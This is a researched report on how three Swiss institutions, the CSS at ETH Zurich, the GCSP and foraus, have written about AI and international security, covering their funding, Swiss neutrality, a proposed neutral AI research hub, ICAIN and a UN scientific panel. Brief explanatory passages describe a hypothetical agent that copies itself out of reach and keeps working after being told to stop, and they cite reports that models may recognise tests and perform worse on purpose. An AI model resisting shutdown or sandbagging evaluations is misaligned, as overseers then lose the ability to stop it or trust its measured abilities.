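# Swiss security policy research on AI: the Center for Security Studies at ETH Zurich, the GCSP and foraus

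## The three institutions and the ideas their work rests on

Since 2018, three Swiss institutions have written about artificial intelligence (AI) as a matter of international security. The Center for Security Studies (CSS) is a research centre and think tank at ETH Zurich, one of Switzerland's two federal technical universities. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP) is an international foundation that trains diplomats and officers and hosts discreet talks. The Swiss Forum on Foreign Policy (foraus) is an association whose mostly young volunteers write policy papers. None of the three trains AI models. Their authors come to the subject from arms control, military strategy and diplomacy. Their proposals include a research hub on neutral ground, a UN scientific panel, rules for autonomous weapons and, in July 2026, a global compact on extreme AI risks.

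Switzerland has no nuclear weapons, belongs to no military alliance and is home to none of the leading AI developers. Its experts can mainly offer the rest of the world a place to meet and a reputation for not taking sides, so it helps to know who pays these experts and what that reputation is based on.

### The Center for Security Studies

The historian Kurt Spillmann founded CSS in 1986 and, according to a profile at James Madison University, shared its direction with Andreas Wenger from 1997. Wenger took over in 2002, and On Think Tanks' *Center for Security Studies at ETH Zurich* still listed him as leader in 2025. Annette Idler, an Oxford scholar of armed conflict and illicit economies, will lead the centre from 2029, according to the ETH Board's *19 new professors appointed at ETH Zurich and EPFL* (2026).

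CSS is legally part of ETH Zurich, so its core funding comes from the university. Most of that money is federal. In 2018 the federal government supplied 72% of ETH Zurich's revenue of CHF 1,848 million. CSS has also had a standing partnership with the defence ministry since 2004 and one with the foreign ministry since 2012. People also move between CSS and the ministries. Daniel Möckli, who runs the think-tank side of CSS, was head of policy planning at the foreign ministry from 2021 to 2024 and before that advised a foreign minister, according to Swiss Re's short biography, *Daniel Möckli*.

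The main series today is the Center for Security Studies' *CSS Policy Briefs*, concise papers in German, French and English that come out monthly except in January and August. Its forerunner, *CSS Analyses in Security Policy*, began in 2006. AI is a side subject in these papers. The briefs numbered 5 to 11, all from 2026, deal with French nuclear deterrence, hybrid threats, coherence in Swiss policy, intelligence services, the militarisation of Russian youth, peace processes and the Swiss maritime flag. An older staff list in nonproliferation.eu's *Center for Security Studies (CSS) at ETH Zürich* gives arms control as a speciality for six of the seven researchers and AI for none, though it surely overstates the focus on arms control because a non-proliferation network hosts it. The most important AI papers come from Wenger and from Sophie-Charlotte Fischer, a political scientist who studies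 technology and great-power competition.

### The Geneva Centre for Security Policy

GCSP's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) traces the centre's purpose to the November 1985 summit between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev at Versoix, just outside Geneva. Ten years later Adolf Ogi, then a member of the Federal Council, Switzerland's seven-member government, initiated a foundation in Geneva as a permanent place for such dialogue. In 1996 Switzerland joined the Partnership for Peace, a NATO programme for cooperation with countries outside the alliance, and GCSP became its practical contribution. Readers in Moscow or Beijing are unlikely to overlook that a neutral country's centre for dialogue developed partly within a NATO programme.

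All five permanent members of the UN Security Council belong to GCSP's Foundation Council, according to the FDFA (the Federal Department of Foreign Affairs, Switzerland's foreign ministry), which counted 52 member states in 2023. The current number is slightly uncertain because GCSP's *About Us* gives 54 in one paragraph and 55, plus the Canton of Geneva, in another. The council's president is the French ambassador Jean-David Levitte.

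Switzerland has kept its influence over GCSP despite the centre's wide membership. According to FDFA's *The Geneva Centres* (2026), the foreign ministry provides "strategic guidance" to GCSP and two sister foundations, one for demining and one for the governance of armed forces and police, and in doing so promotes Switzerland's policy interests. One of its divisions also chairs the steering committee on which the ministries coordinate. Parliament approves the funding every four years. For 2024 to 2027, the Federal Council (2022) requested CHF 130 million for the three centres together, and parliament approved CHF 129.7 million after a vote of 156 to 23 in the lower house, as reported in The Swiss Times' *Parliament Will Continue to Support Geneva Centers* (2023). Adjusted for inflation, the request matched the sum for 2016 to 2019, according to the yearbook Année Politique Suisse.

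The ministry also appointed GCSP's current executive director, Thomas Greminger, jointly with the Foundation Council. He took office in May 2021 (GCSP, 2021). Greminger is a career Swiss diplomat and a former secretary-general of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe. His first mandate ran for four years, and he was still signing as executive director in April 2026. He writes on AI alongside Jean-Marc Rickli, who heads GCSP's work on global and emerging risks, and Tobias Vestner, a lawyer who leads its research and policy advice.

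Most of GCSP's effort goes into other work, though. In 2025 it ran 85 executive seminars and workshops for 1,960 people from more than 130 countries. It also hosted discreet talks, including expert discussions of what a Russia-Ukraine ceasefire would require and a channel for Arctic states that had stopped speaking officially. Its publications are mainly *Policy Briefs*, *Strategic Security Analyses* and the longer *Geneva Papers*.

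These papers carry a disclaimer that the views are the authors' own and do not necessarily reflect those of GCSP or the members of its Foundation Council. Many think tanks print something similar, but GCSP needs it because the United States, Russia and China all sit on the council, and no text on autonomous weapons or nuclear command could satisfy all of them. Without the disclaimer, GCSP could publish only platitudes. A paper by Rickli or Vestner is therefore evidence of its author's views, not of a position held by GCSP, let alone Switzerland.

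### foraus

Students and young professionals founded foraus in 2009. It is an association under the Swiss civil code, with an unpaid board of 12 and about 140 active volunteers, who choose their own topics. On 9 May 2026, its members elected Marianna De Stefano to succeed Elisa Cadelli as president. According to foraus (2026), De Stefano has worked in public-sector consulting and security policy. Sereina Capatt and Marie Hürlimann run the office as co-managing directors.

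*Finanzbericht 2025* (C., Capatt and Helfrich, 2026) reports that foraus had an income of CHF 917,964 in 2025. Public bodies gave CHF 275,636, or 30%, and more than half of that public money came from a federal fund for youth work. The foreign ministry gave CHF 52,975, which was under 6% of total income and about half of what it had given the year before. Foundations supplied most of the rest, with smaller sums from companies such as Novartis and from the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency in Geneva. Volunteers spent 1,060 hours on publications, blogs and media work, about seven months of full-time work for one person.

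foraus publishes little. According to its *Jahresbericht 2025* (2026), it published two papers in 2025, one on banking regulation after the fall of Credit Suisse and one on research cooperation with the EU, and 33 blog posts, the most popular of which drew 138 views. The blog carries a disclaimer similar to the GCSP's. foraus has worked on AI intermittently. It once ran a worldwide campaign on inclusive AI with Swissnex, Switzerland's network of science outposts abroad, through Policy Kitchen, its own online platform for collecting policy ideas. Its main text on AI governance is a 2019 paper by Kevin Kohler and co-authors on a UN scientific panel. More recently, foraus has adopted rules for its own writers' use of AI. Writers may draft with a chatbot if they disclose it, the lead author is responsible for the result, and speculative scenarios must be labelled as hypotheses.

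### Who belongs to the security establishment

A country's security establishment consists of the ministries, armed forces and expert bodies that the state funds and regularly consults. CSS and GCSP both belong to it. CSS is tied to the state through the university budget and its two ministry partnerships, and GCSP through a parliamentary credit, ministerial guidance and a director whom the ministry helped to appoint. The state has handled federal funding for both in a single decision. The parliamentary chronicle by Ammann, Bovey and colleagues (2025), in *Ausgewählte Beiträge zur Schweizer Politik*, has one entry for the renewal of contributions to the three Geneva centres and to ETH's security research centre. CSS and GCSP also share platforms. GCSP's *Geneva Security Debate Explores Strategic Trends Shaping International Security* (2026) reports that CSS experts were the guests at the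 50th Geneva Security Debate.

The label fits foraus badly. No ministry steers it or picks its president, and losing the foreign ministry's grant would hurt foraus but not close it. Still, Switzerland is small, and the same people turn up in different institutions. Benno Zogg led a research team at CSS, co-directed the peace and security programme at foraus and moved to the defence ministry in December 2022, according to foraus' *Benno Zogg*. A foraus paper can therefore contain early versions of an official's later views.

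The institutions' sponsors are more likely to influence which questions researchers ask than what they conclude. Experts sponsored by diplomats and defence planners will tend to ask what governments and armies should do about AI, and less often what its developers should do. None of this is evidence that a ministry has edited anyone's conclusions, and CSS researchers have the ordinary protections of a university.

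### Neutrality, good offices and Geneva

Legally, Swiss neutrality rests on the Hague Conventions of 1907. A neutral state may not take part in a war between other states, supply either side with weapons from its own stocks, or let either side use its territory. If it restricts arms exports by private firms, it must restrict them equally for both sides. The warring parties must not violate its territory. These duties apply to wars between states, but a permanently neutral state such as Switzerland also has a peacetime duty not to join an alliance that would oblige it to fight. Switzerland could join the Partnership for Peace because membership carries no such obligation.

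Neutrality as policy covers everything else a government chooses to do so that others will believe in its neutrality when war comes. In 2022 Switzerland adopted the EU's sanctions against Russia, which the law of neutrality permits. It also refused to let Germany pass Swiss-made ammunition on to Ukraine, a refusal the government thought the law required. Russia nevertheless declared that Switzerland was no longer neutral and turned down a Swiss offer to represent Ukrainian interests in Moscow. A state can therefore meet all its legal duties and still lose the trust of one side. Any plan that relies on Swiss neutrality, including the proposal for a neutral AI research hub, depends more on that trust than on the Hague texts.

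The offer that Russia turned down was an example of good offices, the services a third state provides to parties in conflict. They include hosting talks, carrying messages and mediating. Switzerland, for instance, has represented American interests in Iran since 1980 because the United States and Iran have no embassies in each other's capitals. Neutrality helps with such work but is not required. Norway, a founding member of NATO, has mediated in several wars.

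Much of this happens in Geneva, which matters to arms control because the delegations are already there. The Conference on Disarmament, the standing forum in which states negotiate arms treaties, meets in the city. It produced the texts of the Chemical Weapons Convention and the nuclear test ban, but has agreed no treaty since 1996. Geneva also hosts the meetings of the Biological Weapons Convention and the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty under which states discuss autonomous weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross, guardian of the laws of war, has its headquarters a short walk from the UN.

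Geneva's position as a host of international organisations is not secure. In the early 1990s it applied to host the agency that enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention and lost, as Ammann and colleagues record; the climate and biodiversity secretariats then went to Bonn and Montreal. The government is now spending CHF 269 million to defend the city's role against rival locations and shrinking UN budgets, according to the FDFA's *Federal measures for International Geneva* (2026). AI is part of that effort. Geneva will host the next global AI summit in 2027, and the Federal Council has put Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of the physics laboratory CERN, in charge of achieving its goals, Hediger reports in *Fabiola Gianotti wird KI-Delegierte des Bunderates für Geneva AI Summit 2027*. When a Swiss author argues that the world needs a new AI institution and that Switzerland would suit it, the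 argument may be right, but it is also what the Swiss government would like to hear. A fair test of the argument is whether the same reasoning would support Vienna or Singapore equally well.

### The terms of the debate

Strategic stability is a condition in which no nuclear power has reason to strike first or to start an arms race. It depends on how many of a state's weapons would survive an attack. Suppose a state has 100 warheads and its rival has a 90% chance of destroying each one. On average ten survive, enough to devastate the rival's cities, so the attack makes no sense. Now suppose that better sensors, with AI to sort their data, raise that chance to 99%. On average only one warhead survives, and missile defences might stop it. The threatened state now has reason to fire early in a crisis or to build many more warheads, even though neither side has added any weapons.

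Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the people, sensors, links and computers a state uses to receive warning of an attack and to order and launch its own weapons. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the alarm false. Sunlight on high clouds had triggered it. Even without controlling a launch, AI could influence a decision like Petrov's by shaping what information the officer sees and how certain it appears.

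An autonomous weapon system selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it. Israel's Harpy, a drone from the 1990s, circles until it detects a radar signal and then dives into the source. It meets this definition even though it has no modern AI on board. A drone whose pilot chooses each target by video does not meet it. In UN talks, lethal autonomous weapon systems are called LAWS.

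Frontier AI refers to the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. GPT-4, a language model from the American company OpenAI, was frontier AI in March 2023 but no longer is, so a rule that names particular models soon becomes outdated. An AI agent is a system that plans and carries out a task over many steps with little supervision. For example, an agent told to repair a company's servers reads the logs, writes a fix, installs it and checks the result.

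Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. This would happen with the repair agent if it copied itself to machines its owners could not reach and kept working after they ordered it to stop. It could do this without malice, just because it had a task to finish and was able to get around anyone who interrupted it.

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that AI causes harm on the scale of mass death or lasting damage to civilisation. An example would be a group using a model to help it make and release a pathogen that kills millions. Some authors call roughly the same thing "extreme" risk. "Existential" risk is usually narrower, covering only human extinction or a collapse without recovery.

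The definition leaves open whether the catastrophe comes from war between states, misuse of AI, or systems escaping human control, and these routes can overlap. For example, a faulty warning system that nobody can override in time could turn a crisis between two nuclear powers into a war. The remedies an author proposes usually show which route they have in mind. Those who fear war between states call for hotlines and treaty limits, those who fear misuse call for restrictions on who may use a model and for what, and those who fear runaway systems call for testing, monitoring and a reliable way to shut them down. Good offices suit the danger of war best, since governments can send delegations to Geneva. Which of these routes do researchers at CSS, GCSP and foraus have in mind when they write about catastrophe from AI?

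## 2018 to 2021: the technology race and the proposal for a neutral research hub

The first CSS papers on AI are mostly about power. The researchers feared that the United States and China would compete for control of the technology, that everyone else would depend on the winner, and that haste would cause accidents. They wrote almost nothing about mass death or systems that escape human control. In 2019 two of them proposed an international AI laboratory in a neutral country as a remedy.

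### China's plan and the idea of a race

Sophie-Charlotte Fischer was a doctoral student at CSS in February 2018. In *Künstliche Intelligenz* (Fischer, 2018), she argued that China was steadily closing the gap with the United States in AI and that its ambitions had convinced many observers that a new technology race had begun.

Her main evidence was the AI plan that China's cabinet, the State Council, published in July 2017. She summarised it in three steps: catch up with the United States by 2020, overtake it by 2025 and lead the world by 2030. Her summary describes a more direct race with the United States than the plan does. The plan's goals for 2025 are major theoretical breakthroughs and a world-leading level in some technologies, and they do not mention the United States. Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, had given much the same reading in a speech in November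 2017, and it spread quickly. CSS repeated it in its next analysis of the subject.

The government had still done a lot to carry out the plan within six months, and Fischer listed the steps. The science ministry had invited bids for 13 projects, including an AI chip more powerful than a product of the American firm Nvidia. The government had named Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and the speech-recognition company iFlytek to a national AI team. The industry ministry had set goals for eight kinds of product, including connected cars and face recognition.

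Conditions in China helped too. Under its policy of military-civil fusion, the state pools the resources of the army, private companies and universities. Hundreds of millions of smartphone users generate training data, and weak privacy rules make it easier to collect. Chinese researchers could also build on results that laboratories elsewhere published openly. Fischer listed a shortage of skilled people and the failure to develop top-class AI chips as weaknesses.

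Fischer devoted much of the paper to criticizing Washington. She wrote that the US government was blocking Chinese investment when it should have been extending its own lead. It had shelved a 2016 research plan, cut the White House science office to a quarter of its staff and made immigration harder for the specialists it needed. This criticism was soon out of date, because President Trump signed an order launching an American AI initiative in February 2019. Her point about chips has held up much better. In October 2022 the United States barred the sale of the most advanced AI chips to China, basing its policy mainly on the weakness she had identified.

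In a box on the last page, Fischer advised Swiss politicians to start a public discussion about safe and ethical AI early, saying that a country with such strong technical universities has a particular duty to do so. She also advised them to examine how Swiss training of foreign AI students, foreign investment in Swiss firms and technology transfers affect the civilian and military capacities of other states, and whether those effects are compatible with Swiss values and interests. She mentioned loss of control in only half a sentence, listing shrinking human control over critical decisions among the consequences that nobody had yet properly understood.

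### Europe's niche

Merz (2019) assessed Europe's position in the race in *Europa im globalen KI-Wettlauf*, published in June. In 2017 European authors wrote 28% of the AI papers in Scopus, a large database of academic publications, ahead of China with 25% and the United States with 17%. Europe was far behind in almost everything else. The American market had nearly 40% of the venture capital available for AI and almost half of the world's AI start-ups. Europe also lacked large pools of data shared across its internal borders, and it was losing researchers to better-paying employers abroad.

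European governments were trying to catch up by spending more. The EU wanted to raise public and private investment in AI by at least €20 billion by the end of 2020. France had promised €1.5 billion by 2022, including €665 million for research and education, and Germany €3 billion by 2025, along with at least 100 new professorships. Merz doubted that this would do more than stop the gap from widening, and saw a better chance for Europe in what the EU called human-centred AI, meaning systems developed under strict rules on privacy, transparency and ethics. In this account, the niche was open because US companies put the market first and the Chinese state had other values.

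Merz acknowledged that the American and Chinese models would probably do better in the short run, and that nobody could tell whether Europe's would be competitive later. The EU has since put the European approach into law with its AI Act of 2024, but it remains unclear whether anyone outside Europe will pay extra for regulated AI. Merz gave Switzerland no advice, noting only that a federal working group would report by the autumn of 2019, after which the government would decide whether the country needed an AI strategy.

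### The case for a hub

Fischer and Wenger (2019) started from the same race but wanted to change how it was run. Their paper, published in March 2019 in the CSS series *Policy Perspectives*, sets out what they see as the causes of the race. A few large companies, mostly American or Chinese, have the computing power, data and money that AI research requires. They also offer high salaries and interesting problems, so the best researchers join them and universities fall behind. Governments notice that the technology has both civilian and military uses and begin to treat it as a strategic resource. They fund it, form partnerships with the companies that make it, screen foreign investment and consider export limits.

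AI research had been unusually open until then, with scientists posting their results online. Competition between states discourages this openness. It also creates a belief that whoever moves first in certain areas will keep the advantage, which leads people to put immature systems into use. In the shorter version that Diplomatic Courier republished in June 2019, Fischer and Wenger added that machine-learning systems lack robustness and can cause accidents that their designers did not foresee. Countries without strong AI sectors then have to live with the results, and they depend economically on a handful of companies and politically on decisions made by other governments.

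The safety argument depends on the claim that competition leads to accidents. Suppose two companies are about to release rival systems, and each could first spend six months on tests. If both test, each earns 50. If only one tests, it earns 10 and its rival earns 80. If neither tests, accidents and lost customers leave each with 30. Each company earns more by skipping the tests, whatever its rival does (80 instead of 50, or 30 instead of 10), so both skip them and end up worse off than if both had tested.

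A research laboratory does nothing to these payoffs merely by existing. It could change them by inventing a test that takes two weeks, since there would then be little to gain from leaving it out, or by helping to write rules that bind both companies. Fischer and Wenger gave their hub both of these jobs, among four in all:

- It would do basic research at a level that could compete with the best laboratories anywhere. Most recent progress had come from deep learning, which trains large artificial neural networks on data, but the hub would also pursue other approaches and employ people from related fields such as neuroscience.
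- It would study the risks of AI, including technical failures and automated decisions that nobody can explain. Scholars from the humanities and social sciences would take part.
- Its researchers would help to develop norms and good practice, and would advise the international bodies that govern AI, so that a few powerful actors could not write the rules alone.
- It would teach. Master's and doctoral students would spend part of their training there and take what they had learned to later employers.

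Any state could join the hub. Fischer and Wenger expected a smaller group to start it, and wanted that group to include countries from several regions so that nobody would mistake the project for a European attempt to catch up with America. Members would contribute according to their means, in money or in kind, and would share the results. Branches in other parts of the world could develop applications with local experts. Fischer and Wenger suggested linking the hub to the UN in the same way as the International Atomic Energy Agency, which is autonomous but reports to the General Assembly and the Security Council.

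The paper is a sketch, and its authors said they wanted to start a public debate about the design, but it has some large omissions. It gives no cost estimate, no list of likely founders and no explanation of why the United States or China would join. It cites the International Space Station and CERN as precedents. European states pooled their money at CERN because none of them could afford its particle accelerators alone, and because particle physics has few direct military or commercial uses. In AI, American companies already own more computing power than a group of middle powers could easily buy, and a good result can be worth billions within months. The CERN model makes sense for Switzerland, Finland or Kenya, but it offers much less to the United States and China, whose rivalry the hub was supposed to soften.

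Openness raises another problem. Fischer had described a year earlier how Chinese laboratories benefit from research published elsewhere and how military-civil fusion passes civilian results to the army. For such reasons, she had advised Switzerland to examine whom its universities train. The hub would train students from everywhere and share its findings with every member. Fischer and Wenger would commit it to peaceful purposes, but that commitment can only govern work done at the hub. A more efficient way to train an image-recognition system is as useful to a missile designer as to a hospital. The hub's directors would have to accept that risk or withhold some results, and Fischer and Wenger leave the choice open.

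### Why Switzerland?

Fischer and Wenger gave many reasons for Switzerland to host the hub. The country is neutral, stable and self-reliant, hosts the UN, is outside the EU and has one of the world's most globalised economies. It has experience with talks that include companies and civil society as well as governments, and it worked to keep military research out of CERN. It also has two federal technical universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL in Lausanne, along with start-ups, offices of global technology companies, and a standard of living that might attract researchers away from Silicon Valley. They acknowledged that Switzerland could use the hub to promote itself as a centre of research and a bridge-builder.

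Austria and Singapore meet some of the same criteria. Vienna is a seat of the UN and home to the agency that Fischer and Wenger took as their model, but Austria belongs to the EU and its universities carry less weight in AI. Singapore is outside the EU, has excellent universities and has good relations with both Washington and Beijing, but it has no UN headquarters and nothing like CERN. Switzerland does better on the list as a whole, which supports the proposal. Neutrality does not explain its lead, since Austria is also neutral and Singapore maintains those relations without being neutral. The short version of the article omits the UN seat, CERN and Switzerland's distance from the EU, which are the reasons that set it apart.

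foraus' *Making Sense of AI* (2019) also recommended strengthening Geneva as a neutral centre for digital governance, alongside its main proposal for a UN scientific panel on AI.

### A different way to study AI and power

In *Artificial Intelligence, Forward‐Looking Governance and the Future of Security*, Wenger and Fischer (2021) argued that scholars who study how AI relates to power and security should borrow from science and technology studies (STS), a field that examines how societies and technologies shape each other. They introduced two concepts inspired by STS and applied them to Switzerland to show what traditional approaches might miss.

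A traditional analyst treats AI as a resource, like oil, and counts who has how much of it. By that count Switzerland barely matters, since it has no leading developer and only a small army. Someone trained in science and technology studies (STS) would ask who decides what gets built, who pays for it and what these people expect from it. On this view, it matters that many AI researchers studied in Zurich or Lausanne, that companies fund work at universities in both cities, and that international standards bodies meet in Geneva.

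If officials in Washington believe that Beijing aims to overtake them by 2025, they will act on that belief whether or not the plan contains that goal, and Beijing will respond. A loose summary of the plan can therefore help produce the rivalry it describes. Matthias Leese, another CSS researcher, had already worked on this subject with two colleagues from elsewhere. In *Science, technology, security*, Weiss Evans, Leese and Rychnovska (2020) drew on three of their own attempts to work with security practitioners and saw rich material for STS scholars in such work.

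The approach is good at explaining how people come to fear a technology but less useful for judging whether their fear is justified, a limitation that matters for catastrophic risk.

### Does neutrality make a credible host?

The claim that neutrality would make Switzerland a credible host faced its first serious test in 2022, when the country adopted the EU's sanctions four days after Russia invaded Ukraine. *Switzerland joins EU sanctions against Russia despite neutral status since 1815* (Shields and Koltrowitz, 2022) reported this as a break with the past. That August, Russia rejected a Swiss offer to represent Ukraine. Its foreign ministry's spokesman, Ivan Nechayev, cited the sanctions and said Switzerland could not act as an intermediary either (Cyprus Mail, *Russia says Swiss no longer neutral, can't act as go-between with Ukraine*, 2022).

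This damages the case for a hub less than it might seem. An embassy cannot represent Ukraine in Moscow without Russia's consent, but a laboratory could open without Russia, which has no leading AI developer. American and Chinese consent matters far more, and both governments have continued to meet in Geneva. They held their first official talks on AI there in May 2024 and returned for talks on tariffs a year later. Geneva will also host an AI summit in June 2027, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit* (2026). But a two-day meeting requires much less trust than a laboratory where a country's best scientists would work beside a rival's for years.

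CERN's experience is more worrying for the proposal. After Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the laboratory's member states decided to let their cooperation agreements with Russia and Belarus lapse, and in 2024 several hundred scientists from Russian institutes lost their access. Switzerland had one vote among more than 20. Its neutrality did not make the laboratory neutral, because the members run it and most of them had taken a side. Fischer and Wenger's hub would also belong to its members, so the host's neutrality would not decide whom it excluded. In a crisis over Taiwan, for example, the members would face the same choice about Chinese researchers.

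In January 2025, in its last days in office, the Biden administration issued a rule that sorted countries into three groups for the export of advanced AI chips. A favoured group of 18 allies and partners could buy them with few limits. China, Russia and other states under American arms embargoes could get almost none. Switzerland was in the large group between them, with a national cap of roughly 50,000 advanced chips for 2025 to 2027, although governments and companies could negotiate for more. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, just before most of it was due to take effect.

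The ranking did not punish neutrality. Ireland, which belongs to no military alliance, was among the favoured 18, while Poland and Portugal, both NATO members, were in the capped group with Switzerland. But neutrality brought Switzerland no privileges either, and a hub there would have had to stay within the cap or ask for an exception. The American company xAI had put about 100,000 such chips into a single data centre in 2024. A world-class laboratory in Switzerland would have needed the US government's permission to grow to that size, and US officials would surely have asked about any Chinese members.

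The rule has gone, but Switzerland still depends on American technology. Ibrahim (2025) writes in *Switzerland's uphill climb to AI sovereignty* that the country has spent millions to rely less on American technology companies, and that many people there still consider real independence in AI out of reach. Fischer and Wenger treated neutrality as the difficult thing to find in a host and assumed that money and hardware would follow, but money and hardware are probably harder to find.

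### What Switzerland built

Nobody has built the hub. The closest project is the International Computation and AI Network (ICAIN), which the Swiss foreign ministry and the two federal universities launched with international partners at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2024. According to ETH Zurich (2024), the other founders are the Swiss national supercomputing centre, its Finnish counterpart CSC, the European research network ELLIS and the association Data Science Africa.

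ICAIN allocates computing time and expertise to researchers. They apply with a project, and successful applicants receive only the resources they cannot get elsewhere. They must publish their results and be open about their models and training data. The computing power comes from Alps, the Swiss centre's supercomputer, and LUMI in Finland. CSC's *ICAIN* describes the pilot projects: better weather prediction for African farmers, a smartphone tool that detects plant diseases early, and ethical AI models for humanitarian work.

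ICAIN overlaps in places with the 2019 proposal, in which Fischer and Wenger also wanted to spread access to AI, bring in poorer countries and work on the UN's development goals. But it lacks the main part of their plan. It has no laboratory of its own where the world's best researchers do basic research, and neither the United States nor China is among its founders. CSC mentions safety and the need to address potential risks, but none of the pilot projects is about making advanced AI systems safe. In the FDFA's *Swiss Confederation at the heart of an initiative for global access* (2024), Alexandre Fasel, the senior diplomat who presented ICAIN in Davos, warned that the digital divide would widen if poorer countries could not get the resources for AI projects. ICAIN is a sensible answer to that problem, but it was never meant to slow a technology race.

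ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* describes ICAIN as a "CERN for AI", though one without a central site. Fischer and Wenger had used the same comparison, but there is no good evidence that their paper led to the network. CSS does have ties to two of ICAIN's founders, as it belongs to ETH Zurich and has a standing partnership with another. However, neither ETH Zurich nor the foreign ministry mentioned the proposal when they launched ICAIN, and Fischer and Wenger noted in 2019 that others had already suggested an international research platform, at the AI for Good summit and in discussions at the OECD. The two ideas may have developed among the same small group of people.

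The network's funding suggests a modest undertaking. ETH Zurich announced no budget at the launch and planned to secure the financing during 2024. The need for continued funding was still a theme at a later session on Switzerland's AI projects, summarised in Digital Watch's *Democratizing AI*. ETH Zurich had also expected the network's organisational structures to be in place by 2025, but that year the ITU still called Katharina Frey, a Swiss diplomat, the network's future executive director.

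For comparison, the Centre for Future Generations' *CERN for AI* proposes a European laboratory that would cost €35 billion over three years, or nearly €12 billion a year, several times CERN's annual budget. The EU's own plan, which Swissinfo describes as a network of hubs without a single headquarters, would cover innovation and technology production as well as basic research. Switzerland's main national effort, the Swiss AI Initiative, has CHF 20 million from the body that groups the federal universities and research institutes, plus computing time and outside funds, according to the EPFL AI Center's *Swiss AI Initiative*. It draws on more than 800 researchers, including 70 professors working on AI, and has produced Apertus, a fully open language model. This is a serious programme for a small country, but it is a national one, which the proposed hub was not meant to be.

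Fischer and Wenger's hope of luring top researchers away from the big companies has fared worst. Zhang notes in *In AI arms race, Swiss neutrality is double-edged sword* (2026) that many AI researchers work in Swiss industry, so the country does attract talent. But Netzwoche reports in *Big Tech buhlt um die besten KI-Talente der Schweiz* (2026) that American technology companies hire many of the graduates of ETH Zurich and EPFL. The 2019 paper had explained why people choose such employers. A publicly funded hub would have had to match their computing power and pay every year.

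The official description of ICAIN has changed. In 2024 the foreign ministry presented it as a way to reduce inequality between countries. FDFA's *How Switzerland became a global hub for artificial intelligence* (2026) describes it as an initiative for "trusted, sovereign and fit-for-purpose AI", with which governments can run systems on their own terms. Fischer and Wenger had hoped to bring rivals into one laboratory, whereas ICAIN now offers its partners a way to avoid depending on American or Chinese suppliers. Switzerland has been looking for partners among countries that want this independence. Indian and Swiss representatives met in Bengaluru in the first week of December 2026 to discuss public AI infrastructure, according to IANS's *India, Switzerland look at closer ties on AI infrastructure* (2026).

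## 2019: the proposal for a UN scientific panel on AI, and the panel the UN later set up

Switzerland had no national AI strategy in 2019, so foraus and the San Francisco office of Swissnex held workshops in San Francisco and Zurich to gather ideas for one. Researchers, entrepreneurs, engineers and policy makers came up with 23 proposals. foraus' *Switzerland to Confirm Robot as Cabinet Member* takes its title from the least practical one, which was to give a robot a seat on the Federal Council. A more useful proposal was for Switzerland to join the international panel on AI that France and Canada had proposed in December 2018.

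Three foraus volunteers then developed that idea. In *Making Sense of Artificial Intelligence*, Kohler, Oberholzer and Zahn (2019) argued that the UN should have a scientific panel on AI and that Switzerland should help to design it. Their model was the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose scientists assess published climate research and report to governments. Kevin Kohler was studying international affairs, Pascal Oberholzer was an engineer and Nicolas Zahn was an IT consultant; none was an AI researcher. But they had links with CSS. Kohler did research there from 2019 to 2022, according to foraus' *Kevin Kohler*, and Sophie-Charlotte Fischer commented on a draft.

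### Four gaps

By 2019 companies, universities, the OECD and an alliance of Chinese universities and technology firms had published ethical principles for AI. Kohler and colleagues thought these efforts left four gaps.

Most of the principles expressed hopes and set no red lines. The paper cited an experiment with 168 students and software developers in which a professional code of ethics had no observed effect on their decisions. It called for turning the principles into standards that an inspector can certify.

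Nobody was measuring the progress of AI properly either. No institution even kept track of how much computing power the world had and where it was. The proposal cited weather forecasting as proof that people can learn to predict very complex processes if they collect the data.

The third problem was participation. Western countries had dominated the discussion so far, although AI would affect everyone and China was about to become one of its main developers. The last problem was that governments had no shared idea of the future they wanted. They hadn't had one when the internet developed either, but Kohler and colleagues thought it especially important to think ahead about machines that might one day outperform people at everything.

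The measurement gap has since narrowed. In its *Preliminary Report*, published in July 2026, the UN's new Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says that 75% of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI clusters is in the United States and 15% is in China. The participation gap is still wide. The panel cites a UN count of 118 countries, most of them in the global South, that take no part in the major discussions on governing AI.

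### How far AI resembles climate change

Kohler and colleagues compared AI with climate change before proposing a similar panel. Both problems are complex and uncertain, and both harm other countries and later generations. A country that regulates either one strictly may lose business to a country that does not, so governments have to act together. Cooperation matters even more, they added, because of "extreme tail risks", which are unlikely outcomes at the far end of what could happen. A 1% chance of 100 million deaths, for example, has the same expected death toll as the certain death of one million people, but anyone who reports only the most likely outcome will leave it out.

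The authors also saw differences between AI and climate change. AI could do far more good than a warmer climate. Armies can use it directly, which makes arms races and malicious use bigger concerns. Almost everyone wants little or no warming, but people disagree about what long-term future they want with AI.

Another difference from climate science makes an AI panel's work harder than Kohler and colleagues expected. Climate scientists can relate most of their findings to the planet's average temperature, but AI has no such single measure, and the tests that researchers use instead become less useful over time. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI explains that models may have memorised the answers to published tests, that they now get nearly perfect scores on many of them, and that they may recognise when they are being tested and deliberately perform worse.

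In the comparison, Kohler and colleagues repeated an estimate that now looks much too high, that computer hardware could use between 20% and 50% of the world's energy by 2030. The International Energy Agency put data centres at about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024 and expected just under 3% in 2030. Those figures exclude phones and home computers, but these cannot make up the difference.

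### The design

The first of the paper's six suggestions was to open the panel to every country and make it part of the UN. France and Canada had first wanted to launch their own panel within the G7 and then, possibly because the United States objected, moved it towards the OECD, whose members are mostly rich democracies. Kohler and colleagues warned that although a small group can agree faster, states left out of the drafting may reject the result, as Brazil, India and China had done with the Budapest Convention on cybercrime. They also wanted rich countries to pay for travel and training for experts from poorer ones. The IPCC had spent about half of its early budget on such help.

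Governments would nominate the scientists (B). Companies and civil society could observe and submit material but not vote on the reports. This arrangement was a compromise, since the United States and its technology companies preferred to keep governments mostly out of running the internet, while China and Russia wanted governments in charge. The proposal also suggested a broad public dialogue about which AI future is desirable.

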